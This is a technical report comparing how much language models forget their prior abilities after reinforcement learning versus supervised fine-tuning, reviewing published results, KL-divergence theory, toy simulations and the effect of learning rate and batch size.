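# When reinforcement learning makes language models forget as much as supervised fine-tuning

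## The claim that reinforcement learning forgets less, and what counts as an exception

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model, usually to improve it at one thing, such as answering chemistry questions or calling software tools. The training changes weights that the model's other abilities also depend on, so a model that improves at chemistry may get worse at programming. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have studied it in neural networks since the late 1980s. In this report, the starting model is the model before the fine-tuning being studied, and its prior abilities are what it could do outside the new task, as measured by benchmarks. Forgetting is any fall in those benchmark scores after training, whatever the cause, so a model that still knows an answer but no longer writes it in the format the grader requires has also forgotten.

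Most fine-tuning uses either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, or reinforcement learning (RL), in which it writes its own answers and learns from their scores. Two concurrent papers, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026), reported that models lose much less of their prior abilities with RL than with SFT, for similar progress on the new task. This difference is RL's retention advantage. It shrinks or disappears in some documented cases, but these are not all evidence of the same thing, and how to sort them depends on exactly what the two papers measured.

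### The two training methods

For SFT, someone supplies a prompt $x$ together with an example answer $y^*$. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) of that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the model could already answer the prompt correctly in its own words. If the example phrases a correct answer differently, the loss still pulls the model toward the example's phrasing.

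RL needs a reward $r(x,y)$ in place of an example answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Chen and colleagues write the quantity to maximize as

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} r(x,y)\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\big).$$

The first term, a sum over all possible answers, is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on their order. Here the model in training comes first and the starting model second. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, and many RL runs set it to zero.

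Without the penalty, RL by policy gradient amounts to minimizing a loss that looks a lot like the one for SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues put the two side by side, and the RL one is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(x,y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The answer $y$ now comes from the model itself, and a weight $A(x,y)$, called the advantage, multiplies the answer's log-probability. A negative advantage lowers the answer's probability, which SFT never does directly.

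RL algorithms differ mainly in how they compute that weight. REINFORCE, the classical algorithm, can use the reward itself. If the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, wrong answers then contribute nothing, and the procedure is the same as SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh at every step. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of five answers are right, the average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. If all five are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update for that prompt. GRPO also limits how far one batch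 of samples can move the model, and its original version includes the KL penalty. Older methods such as PPO train a second network to estimate a baseline, in place of the group average that GRPO uses.

Training data is on-policy if it is sampled from the model in its current state, and off-policy if it comes from any other source, such as a human expert, a larger model, or an older version of the same model. SFT on a fixed set of examples is off-policy even if the starting model generated them, because the model changes as soon as training begins.

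### What the two studies found

Chen and colleagues measure both sides of the bargain as differences in accuracy. Write $a_{\text{before}}$ and $a_{\text{after}}$ for the model's accuracy on the new task before and after training, and $b_{j,\text{before}}$ and $b_{j,\text{after}}$ for its accuracy on the $j$-th of $M$ benchmarks of prior abilities. Then

$$\text{gain} = a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}, \qquad \text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(b_{j,\text{before}} - b_{j,\text{after}}\right).$$

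Both are in percentage points. A negative drop means that prior abilities improved.

They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, two from the Llama 3 family (1B and 8B parameters) and two from Qwen 2.5 (1.5B and 7B), on one of three new tasks at a time. IFEval tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, such as a word limit. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that combines given numbers into a target. After training on one task, they measured the drop on the other two plus MATH (competition problems) and two safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. For the SFT arm, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the example answers, and the researchers kept only correct ones. The RL arm used GRPO with five answers per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.05. Both arms trained for two passes over the data. For the two larger models,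 Chen and colleagues report these results:

| Starting model | New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
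| Qwen-2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The contrast is starkest for the Llama model trained on MMLU. SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average score on the other benchmarks by 38.5. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points and the average on the other benchmarks by 0.2. In the two smaller models, the drops after SFT ranged from 6.2 to 29.5 points, while no drop after GRPO exceeded 1.6.

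The Countdown results may be unreliable as a comparison of SFT and GRPO. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) left Countdown out when they reran parts of this study in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, because its released SFT examples contain no reasoning steps. If the original runs used the same examples, SFT trained the model to give an expression immediately, while GRPO let it reason first. That could explain much of the gap between the gains of 25.5 and 60.4, and perhaps some of the drop. Chen and colleagues also tested conversation with AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's reply to GPT-4's. The Llama model's win rate was 41.6% before training, 42.0% after GRPO on Countdown, and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. It seems more likely that the SFT model stopped writing conversational replies than that it lost knowledge. This still counts as forgetting under the definition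 above, but the cause may be the examples more than SFT itself.

Shenfeld and colleagues worked with one text model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, and three new text tasks: mathematics questions from the Open-Reasoner-Zero dataset, chemistry questions from SciKnowEval, and tool use from ToolAlpaca, where the model has to produce the right software calls. (A fourth experiment taught a robot-control model to pick up a can.) The RL arm was GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For the SFT arm they needed worked solutions, and they got them from stronger models: DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, again keeping only answers that matched the known result. Six benchmarks stood for prior abilities:

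- HellaSwag, choosing the sensible continuation of a passage
- TruthfulQA, avoiding common falsehoods
- MMLU
- IFEval
- WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to
- HumanEval, writing short programs

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models for their comparison, whereas Chen and colleagues' table has one row of settings per method. The SFT sweep covered five learning rates, four batch sizes, two learning-rate schedules and one or two passes over the data. The RL sweep covered five learning rates and one or two updates per batch of samples. They plotted each finished model's new-task accuracy against its prior-ability accuracy and looked for each method's Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other model from the same method scores higher on one measure without scoring lower on the other. They then kept the models within two accuracy points of the frontier and fitted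 a curve through them.

The RL curve is nearly flat, meaning that prior abilities stay about where they were as new-task accuracy rises. The SFT curve falls on all three text tasks, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss. In chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some of the prior abilities at modest new-task accuracy but lost them quickly as that accuracy neared its maximum. Repeating the SFT runs on chemistry with larger 7B and 14B models gave the same trade-off. The RL runs were not repeated at those sizes, so the direct comparison covers only a 3B model.

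Later work has mostly agreed. In *GFT* (2026), SFT on a new domain substantially reduced performance on two sets of arithmetic word problems and somewhat reduced it on the science part of MMLU, while GRPO largely preserved performance on all three. By October 2026, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues) treated the difference as an empirical fact and set out to prove why it might arise, using a simplified classification model in which SFT forgets even though every example answer is correct. Both original groups attribute the difference to on-policy data, which Shenfeld and colleagues connect to a small KL divergence from the starting model.

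### Why gains have to match

A small drop in prior abilities means little unless we know how much the model learned. Joshi and colleagues point out that SFT with a learning rate of zero retains every prior ability perfectly. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a small RL run lost only 0.2 points on average, but it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 44.8% to just 47.2%. Many SFT runs that changed the model only slightly might have lost as little for the same 2.4-point gain. GRPO results are especially easy to misread in this way, because prompts that the model always gets wrong produce no learning signal. On a task far beyond the starting model's ability, GRPO would leave the model nearly unchanged and therefore show almost no forgetting.

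Chen and colleagues' table mostly passes this test. On MMLU with the Llama model, and on Countdown with both models, GRPO gained more than SFT and dropped less, so no adjustment for gain could put SFT ahead. On MMLU with the Qwen model, the gains differ by a point and the drops by more than 14 points. On IFEval, SFT gained about 7 points more than GRPO with both models, but it also dropped more, by over 24 points with Llama and 5.4 points with Qwen. The Llama result favors GRPO by almost any standard. The Qwen result is closer. Joshi and colleagues score a run by subtracting its drop from its gain, and by that measure the Qwen SFT run comes out slightly ahead, at 18.6 against 16.8 for GRPO. That row is neither a clear exception to the claim nor a clear confirmation of it.

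Dividing the drop in prior ability by the gain on the new task does not make methods comparable, because forgetting does not grow in proportion to learning. In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry and tool-use runs, SFT lost much more prior ability gaining the last few points of new-task accuracy than gaining the first few. An SFT run stopped early would therefore give a very different ratio from one trained to its maximum accuracy. Comparing whole frontiers avoids this, since they show each method's prior-ability score at any chosen level of new-task accuracy. But if the sweep used to draw a frontier misses the best settings for SFT, the SFT curve will be too low.

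Chance also limits how precisely anyone can match two runs. Joshi and colleagues ran each configuration with three random seeds. For the 8B Llama model, the standard deviation of the average prior-ability score was between 0.2 and 0.8 points. The gain sometimes varied far more, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points for GRPO on MMLU. Drops that differ by less than a point are best treated as ties.

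### Three kinds of exception

The published claim is that, for a similar gain on the new task, RL reduces a model's earlier abilities less than SFT does. People often read two further claims into this, that RL causes almost no forgetting and that SFT inevitably causes it. Evidence against one of these three claims doesn't necessarily count against the others, so the cases in the literature fall into three groups, one for each claim.

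**(a) RL drops as much as SFT in a matched comparison.** Both methods start from the same model, train on the same new task and improve on it by a similar amount, but RL's scores on a shared set of benchmarks fall as much as SFT's or more. Only this kind of evidence directly contradicts the claim. It is also the hardest to produce, because researchers have to pay for and tune both training runs and find a setting where RL does real damage. In a toy simulation by Chen and colleagues, which used bell curves in place of language models, the stand-in for RL lost slightly more than the stand-in for SFT at the same gain. This shows only that such a reversal is possible in principle.

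**(b) SFT with better tuning or better data forgets as little as RL.** In these cases RL still forgets little, but it loses its advantage because SFT improves. Joshi and colleagues found this in the Llama and MMLU setting from the table above when they lowered the learning rate and batch size of SFT. The data can matter as well. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B wrote the example answers used to train two student models. The Qwen student forgot much less than the student from Google's Gemma family, and it even beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Overall, SFT still forgot more than RL in that study. These results refute the idea that SFT is bound to forget, and they weaken any explanation in which off-policy data must do harm. They don't refute the observation that RL was safer at the settings people actually used, which matters a good deal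 to someone who can afford only one training run.

**(c) RL damages an ability, and nobody ran SFT for comparison.** Such a report counts against the idea that RL hardly forgets, but it doesn't show which method forgets more. In *CapTrack* (2026), for example, GRPO on legal text lowered scores by about 4% of their starting values (not 4 points) across groups of capabilities, with larger losses in instruction following and in keeping to a required format. This result would support the retention advantage if SFT with the same gain had lowered scores by 15%, and contradict it if SFT had lowered them by only 1%. Many of the most worrying findings about RL lack this comparison, because researchers who study what RL does to a reasoning model often have no reason to train a second one with SFT. Such a finding could directly contradict the claim only if an SFT run with a matched gain were added.

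## Why reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model, and when it does not

Shenfeld and colleagues explain RL's retention advantage with two claims. The first is that RL tends to find a solution to a new task that changes the model's answers very little compared with other solutions. The second is that a model whose answers change little on the new task keeps more of its other abilities. They prove the first claim in a simplified setting, but their evidence for the second is experimental. If either claim fails for a given task, their explanation gives no reason to expect RL to cause less forgetting on that task.

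### The nearest model that is always right

The argument measures change with KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same possible answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

KL($P$‖$Q$) is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $P$ gives positive probability to an answer that has zero probability under $Q$. We write KL(new‖start) when the trained model comes first and KL(start‖new) when the starting model does.

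Suppose the starting model answers some prompt wrongly with probability 0.6, gives a correct answer A with probability 0.3, and gives a different correct answer B with probability 0.1. Sample many answers and throw away the wrong ones. Three quarters of what remains is A and one quarter is B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this filtered distribution has a smaller KL(new‖start) than any other distribution that is always correct. Let $p$ be the starting model's distribution, $S$ the set of correct answers, and $p(S)$ their total probability, here 0.4. Any distribution $q$ that contains only correct answers satisfies

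$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln p(S).$$

The last term is the same for every $q$. The term before it is zero only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot \mid S)$, the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. So the smallest possible distance is $-\ln 0.4 = \ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$.

SFT has no such tendency to stay close to the starting model. If all the example answers are B, the model learns to always answer B, which puts it at a distance of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ from the starting model. If they are all A, the distance is $\ln(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$. How far SFT moves the model depends on which correct answer the examples use, whereas a right-or-wrong reward is the same for both.

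Suppose that only B is correct. RL and SFT must then both end at B, at a distance of 2.30, so RL has no advantage. In general, the shortest distance to an always-correct model is minus the logarithm of the starting model's success rate, which is 0.92 for a success rate of 40% and 4.6 for 1%. By this argument, RL can beat SFT by the most when a task has many correct answers and the model already finds some of them fairly often, and by little or nothing when only one answer is acceptable.

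It remains to connect this to how RL actually trains. Since RL with a right-or-wrong reward amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as alternating between two operations:

$$q_t = \arg\min_{q \in P^*} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_t), \qquad \pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, \pi).$$

Here $P^*$ is the set of always-correct distributions and $\Pi$ is the set of distributions the model can represent. The left operation removes wrong answers from the current model $\pi_t$, and the right one fits the model to what remains. They prove that repeating these two steps leads to the always-correct model in $\Pi$ with the smallest KL(new‖start).

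### What the proof assumes

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The reward is 1 or 0, and the number of possible answers is finite.
- The starting model is right at least occasionally.
- The representable distributions form a convex family. The detailed proof uses an exponential family in which every answer has positive probability.
- That family contains an always-correct model.
- Each fitting operation is exact, or the errors shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

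Taken literally, the conditions on the family of distributions contradict each other. A model that gives every answer some probability also gives wrong answers some probability, so it can't always be correct. The result presumably describes a limit that training approaches. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge a different problem. The distributions a neural network can represent don't generally form the required kind of family, so RL may not reach the nearest solution exactly.

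The assumption about fitting probably matters more. In practice, RL takes one small gradient step and then samples again, and small steps add more probability to whichever correct answer is already more common. In the simplest model, which stores one score (a logit) per answer and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the policy gradient for an answer's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average reward in the example is 0.4, so A's score initially rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B's at 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The original ratio of 3 to 1 therefore grows, even though both answers earn the same reward.

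*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports this in a toy environment with three correct answers, where GRPO eventually concentrated the probability on the correct answer that was most likely at the start. In our example, RL would then end at A alone, at a distance of 1.20, which is much closer than SFT on B but no closer than SFT on A. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar result for RLVR, a collapse onto one strategy that a fixed KL penalty cannot always prevent. By contrast, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* proves, in its own simplified setting, that RL amplifies every valid strategy of the starting model, while SFT reinforces only the demonstrated ones. Both results can hold at different points in a run. In the one-score-per-answer model, B's probability rises at first, while wrong answers still have a lot of probability to lose, and falls later.

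There is also a mismatch between the theorem and the experiments. The theorem is about KL(new‖start), but the quantity that Shenfeld and colleagues found to predict forgetting best is KL(start‖new). For a model that is always correct, KL(start‖new) is infinite, because the starting model sometimes gives wrong answers that the new one never gives. To compare the two orders we need models that still make some mistakes. Here are three that are wrong 10% of the time:

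| New model | Wrong | A | B | KL(new‖start) | KL(start‖new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B scaled up evenly | 0.10 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Almost no B | 0.10 | 0.8999 | 0.0001 | 0.81 | 1.44 |
| More B than A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Even scaling gives the smallest distance in both orders. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives a decomposition showing that, at any given success rate, KL(start‖new) is smallest when the correct answers keep their original proportions to one another and the wrong answers do too. The same algebra works for KL(new‖start). But the two orders can rank other solutions differently. The model with almost no B is closer to the start than the model with more B than A according to KL(new‖start), and farther from it according to KL(start‖new). If real RL concentrates on the answers it already favored, then KL(new‖start), the measure in the theorem,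 makes it look more conservative than KL(start‖new), the measure that best predicted forgetting.

### Bell curves in place of a language model

Chen and colleagues analyzed the same question using KL divergence. SFT minimizes KL(target ‖ model), which becomes very large if the model misses part of the target, so SFT should spread probability over everything the target covers. RL with a KL penalty minimizes KL(model ‖ target), where the target is the starting model reweighted toward rewarded answers. Minimizing KL in this direction lets the model concentrate on one part of the target and ignore the rest. On this reasoning, RL should forget more than SFT, but they found the opposite in their experiments with language models.

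Researchers used a simulation to look for the reason. The target distribution had two bell-shaped peaks. The old peak, representing prior knowledge, was centered at −3 and held 75% of the probability. The new peak, representing the new task, was centered at 3.5 and held 25%. They measured gain and drop as changes in how much of the new and old peaks, respectively, the model's own curve overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1.

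When the model was a single bell curve over the old peak, it had to move or stretch away from that peak to learn the new task. At a gain of 0.9, the SFT-like objective had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak and the RL-like objective had lost 0.70, in line with the usual reasoning. The result reversed when the model had two peaks, one near the old peak and a spare one centered at 0.5. The RL-like objective moved the spare peak to the new task and left the other largely in place. The SFT-like objective also moved probability out of the old peak, and lost 0.12 of its overlap at the same gain. With a lower learning rate, it kept the old peak but didn't reach the new one, though it might have done so if the runs had continued past 1,000 steps.

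Adding the spare peak cut the drop under the SFT-like objective from 0.64 to 0.12, a much larger change than the 0.06 difference between the two objectives in the one-peaked case. In this simulation, having a spare peak for the new task seems to matter more than the direction of the KL divergence. Chen and colleagues think real language models are more like the two-peaked case, which is plausible, but the simulation can't establish it.

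In the two-peaked case, the RL-like objective also began to lose the old peak when Chen and colleagues increased the distance between the spare peak and the new task from 3 to 4, 5 and 6. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which the nearest correct model gets farther away as the starting model's success rate falls. But nobody has worked out what a distance of 6 would correspond to in a language model, so the simulation doesn't show which real tasks are too far away.

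Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove theorems about the two-peaked case. Their model puts a fraction $\beta$ of its probability on old behavior and the rest on new behavior. The desired outcome keeps a fraction $\alpha$ on old behavior. They prove that SFT on new-task data alone drives $\beta$ to zero, even if the model already represents both behaviors perfectly. In the simplest case, where the two behaviors don't overlap, the SFT loss is $\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $\beta$. The first term falls steadily from 1.39 at $\beta = 0.75$ to 0 at $\beta = 0$, because any probability kept on old behavior makes the new-task examples less likely.

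The RL-like objective is smallest at $\beta = \alpha$, so it preserves the old behavior. It also barely disturbs the shape of that behavior if the two peaks are far apart. The disturbance is limited by bounds on how often old samples get mistaken for new ones. These bounds contain the factor $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The factor falls from about 0.61 at a distance of 2 to about 0.01 at a distance of 6.

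Much of the contrast, however, comes from the choice of target. The target of the RL-like objective is a mixture that includes the old behavior, while the target of the SFT objective is the new behavior only. Liang and colleagues point out that the comparison depends on these targets as well as on the objectives. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan themselves show that if a fraction $\lambda$ of the SFT data comes from the old behavior, SFT keeps the old behavior at exactly that fraction. If the target of the RL-like objective were only the new behavior, minimizing it would also require abandoning the old one. In the case without overlap, its KL would be infinite for any $\beta$ above zero.

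RL with a KL penalty has a target that contains the starting model's behavior, but this theory can't fully explain Shenfeld and colleagues' result, because their RL runs forgot little without such a penalty. The simulation also may not carry over to language models, because its bell curves have no prompts. Any probability given to the new task must be taken from other outputs, possibly those for the old task. A language model has a separate distribution for each prompt, so making a chemistry answer more likely takes no probability away from answers to programming questions and can affect them only through the shared weights.

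The theory identifies one way RL can forget even when its target is right. RL learns only from what it samples. If old behavior makes up 1% of the model's output and each batch has 64 samples, about 53% of batches contain no old behavior. Those updates optimize only for the new task. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that mixing in appropriately weighted old samples fixes this without changing the objective.

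### Does distance on the new task predict forgetting?

Everything so far concerns the model's answers to new-task prompts, or leaves prompts out entirely. Forgetting happens on other prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that makes the gap explicit. They train vision-language models, but the bound applies to any model that writes one token at a time. If an old task has rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of at most $H$ tokens, then

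$$|\text{change in average reward on the old task}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\, \bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{new})},$$

where $\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL per token, with the model from before the new training first, measured on *old-task* prompts and that model's own partial answers. KL on the new task can stand in for this only if the two tasks are similar enough. The bound is also very loose. With answers of up to 1,000 tokens, guaranteeing a change of less than 5 percentage points would require an average KL below 0.000005 per token. So small KL on the right prompts does guarantee retention in principle, but at realistic sizes the guarantee is of little use, and whether KL on the new task predicts forgetting is a question for experiments.

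The strongest evidence in its favor comes from a small image classifier. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd and to recognize items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The network answered the parity question by naming a digit, and any digit with the right parity counted as correct. The researchers used GRPO with and without a KL penalty, and SFT with several labeling schemes. One scheme labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another randomly labeled each even digit 0 or 4 and each odd digit 1 or 5. They had about 500 runs per method, counting checkpoints saved during training.

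In the digits experiment, the RL and SFT results fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against KL(start‖new). The two SFT labelings above led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but they followed this curve too. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). KL(new‖start), the version in the theorem, gave an $R^2$ of 0.93, so the mismatch between theorem and experiment matters little in this setting. Measures of how much the weights or internal activations changed predicted forgetting much less well, with $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58.

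For language models the fit was weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. They also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, which were unrelated to the new task. The RL model scored 0.94 on a similarity scale where 1 means unchanged, while an SFT model with similar new-task accuracy scored 0.56. This supports the idea that RL disturbs the model less in general, but it doesn't show that KL on the new task is the reason. *GFT* reports a consistent ranking for a 1.5B mathematics model, in which SFT moved farthest from the starting model and GRPO stayed close. But with so few methods, many other measures would have given the same order.

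Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL(start‖new) and the drop across 18 runs with their two smaller models, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variation. KL did separate RL from SFT, with GRPO having both the smallest KL and the smallest drop for each model and task. It was much worse at ranking the SFT runs. When the 1B Llama model trained on MMLU, SFT on a larger model's answers produced a KL of 48.4 and a drop of 28.9 points, while SFT on the model's own earlier answers produced a smaller KL of 39.3 but a larger drop of 34.6 points.

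KL seems to predict forgetting even less well across tasks. With the same Llama model, GRPO on Countdown had a KL of 70.6 and no drop, while SFT on IFEval had a KL of 61.1 and a drop of 26.2 points. However, KL values from different tasks may not be comparable, since long answers can accumulate more KL than short ones. The relationship could therefore be tighter within each task than the low correlation in the pooled data suggests. Chen and colleagues had only three training methods per model and task, which is too few to tell.

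*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relationship between KL and forgetting on two datasets of new knowledge, using a 7B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model. On one dataset, higher KL went with more forgetting of instruction following and mathematics. On the other, a set of biomedical questions called BioASQ, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation used only six data points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant by the usual test. The negative results are a reason to doubt that KL reliably predicts forgetting everywhere, but they could be due to chance, and so could the moderate positive ones.

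Two studies from May 2026 report a more direct conflict, in which RL moved at least as far from the starting model as SFT did but forgot less. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on science questions. They measured KL(start‖new) on the benchmarks of prior abilities, which is closer to the quantity in Luo and colleagues' bound than KL on the new task. The RL model had a larger KL than the SFT model but kept more of its prior abilities.

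Rojas Nunez and colleagues propose that RL preserves the model's circuits, the sets of internal components that produce a particular behavior. They found 297 attention heads in the starting model that mattered for answering chemistry questions. The RL model's circuit still contained about 68% of them and the SFT model's about 52%. But these heads were chosen for their role in chemistry, the new task, so keeping them doesn't obviously explain why the model remained good at other tasks, such as following instructions. The RL run began from the finished SFT model, so the study compares SFT with SFT followed by RL. The extra training may account for some of the extra KL. Starting from the SFT model would also mean that RL partly reversed the damage done by SFT instead of avoiding it. The study also reports smaller task gains for RL, so part of the difference in forgetting may come from RL learning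 less.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* compares several ways of training a 0.6B Qwen model on GSM8K. It measures drift with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which here compares word-level features of the text written by the starting model and the trained one. The results are as follows, with forgetting averaged over TruthfulQA and MMLU:

| Training | GSM8K change (points) | Drift (MMD) | Forgetting (points) |
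|---|---|---|---|
| Mild SFT | +6.4 | 0.00956 | −0.15 |
| Aggressive SFT | −2.8 | 0.01093 | 6.35 |
| RL | +2.4 | 0.01098 | 0.20 |
| Distillation from the mild SFT model | +6.4 | 0.01470 | 0.60 |
| Distillation from the aggressive SFT model | +1.8 | 0.01092 | 1.55 |

In both distillation runs, the model being trained wrote the beginning of an answer and the SFT model supplied a continuation for it to learn. Aggressive SFT and RL drifted by almost the same amount, but the aggressive SFT run forgot about 30 times as much. The run that drifted most forgot very little. According to the study, forgetting depends less on drift than on where the training signal applies, and correcting text the model would actually write does less damage than correcting someone else's text.

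This doesn't refute the KL account, because MMD on word features is a cruder measure that could easily miss changes KL would detect. It also doesn't show that RL is safer than SFT at a matched gain, since the aggressive SFT run made the model worse at GSM8K. The mild SFT run is arguably more important. It gained more than twice as much as RL and forgot nothing on average, which makes it an exception of type (b), although the evidence comes from only one small model and two retention benchmarks.

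KL and forgetting don't always rise together, because KL counts every change in the probability of an answer, including changes in wording that don't affect whether the answer is correct. A model could rephrase all its answers and still get every question right, or change one formatting habit and fail most of a benchmark. KL on the new task does seem to be a good indicator of whether a run behaved more like typical RL or typical SFT, but the evidence that it determines how much a language model forgets is much weaker.

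### Supervised examples that forget less than RL

If the distribution a model ends up with determines how well it keeps its prior abilities, then SFT on the right examples should preserve them as well as RL does. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with the digit classifier. For each image, they took the starting network's probabilities for the ten digits, removed the digits with the wrong parity, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. They then drew labels from this "oracle" distribution and trained on them with ordinary SFT. In the earlier example, three quarters of the training answers would be A and one quarter would be B.

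SFT on these labels gave the best trade-off of any method tested, including RL. A network trained with SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL to within noise. So in this setting, RL's advantage over ordinary SFT came from the output distribution it reached, which SFT could reach too. In theory, RL should have reached the oracle distribution itself. Its slightly worse result suggests that it did not, perhaps because of the drift toward initially likely answers described above.

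Liang and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion using a simplified classifier that separates an answer's content from its style. For example, "4" and "four" have the same content but different styles. SFT and RL push the content in the same direction, but SFT also learns the teacher's preferred style, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on an old task. In an idealized version, where each update averages over all possible prompts, the difference between SFT and RL disappears if the teacher uses all correct styles equally often. It also disappears if the new task's prompts are centered on zero, because the style preference then doesn't push the classifier in a consistent direction. Even with a biased teacher, continued SFT with small enough steps eventually brings the errors on both tasks back to zero in this version. But in simulations with a limited number of samples,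 SFT still made more errors than RL after training with an unbiased teacher.

By the argument at the start of this section, we can sample from a language model's oracle distribution, the nearest one that is always correct, by sampling from the starting model and discarding the wrong answers. Chen and colleagues trained on such samples in the MMLU run mentioned above, and it worked much less well than the digit experiment would suggest. The 1B Llama model lost 34.6 points after SFT on its own earlier answers, and its KL from the starting model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. Training settings also affect how closely a model fits its examples. This one saw at most five answers per question and made two passes over the data, so it may have fitted those particular answers too closely instead of the distribution they came from.

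## Learning rate and batch size

A 1B Llama model lost 34.6 points after SFT on its own earlier answers at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. Joshi and colleagues trained the same model on the same task at a fifth of that rate, with smaller batches and answers from a larger model, and it lost only 2.7 points. So some of the largest drops recorded after SFT may be due more to the size of the training steps than to the data. If that's right, part of RL's retention advantage comes from comparing RL with poorly tuned SFT.

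### How the size of a step affects forgetting

One training step changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, u_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $u_t$ is a direction computed from one batch of examples. Both Chen and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues use AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. A gradient ten times as large therefore doesn't produce a step ten times as large, and the learning rate mostly determines how far each step moves the model. The batch size determines how many steps there are. Two passes over 12,000 examples take about 188 steps with a batch size of 128, and 1,500 steps with a batch size of 16.

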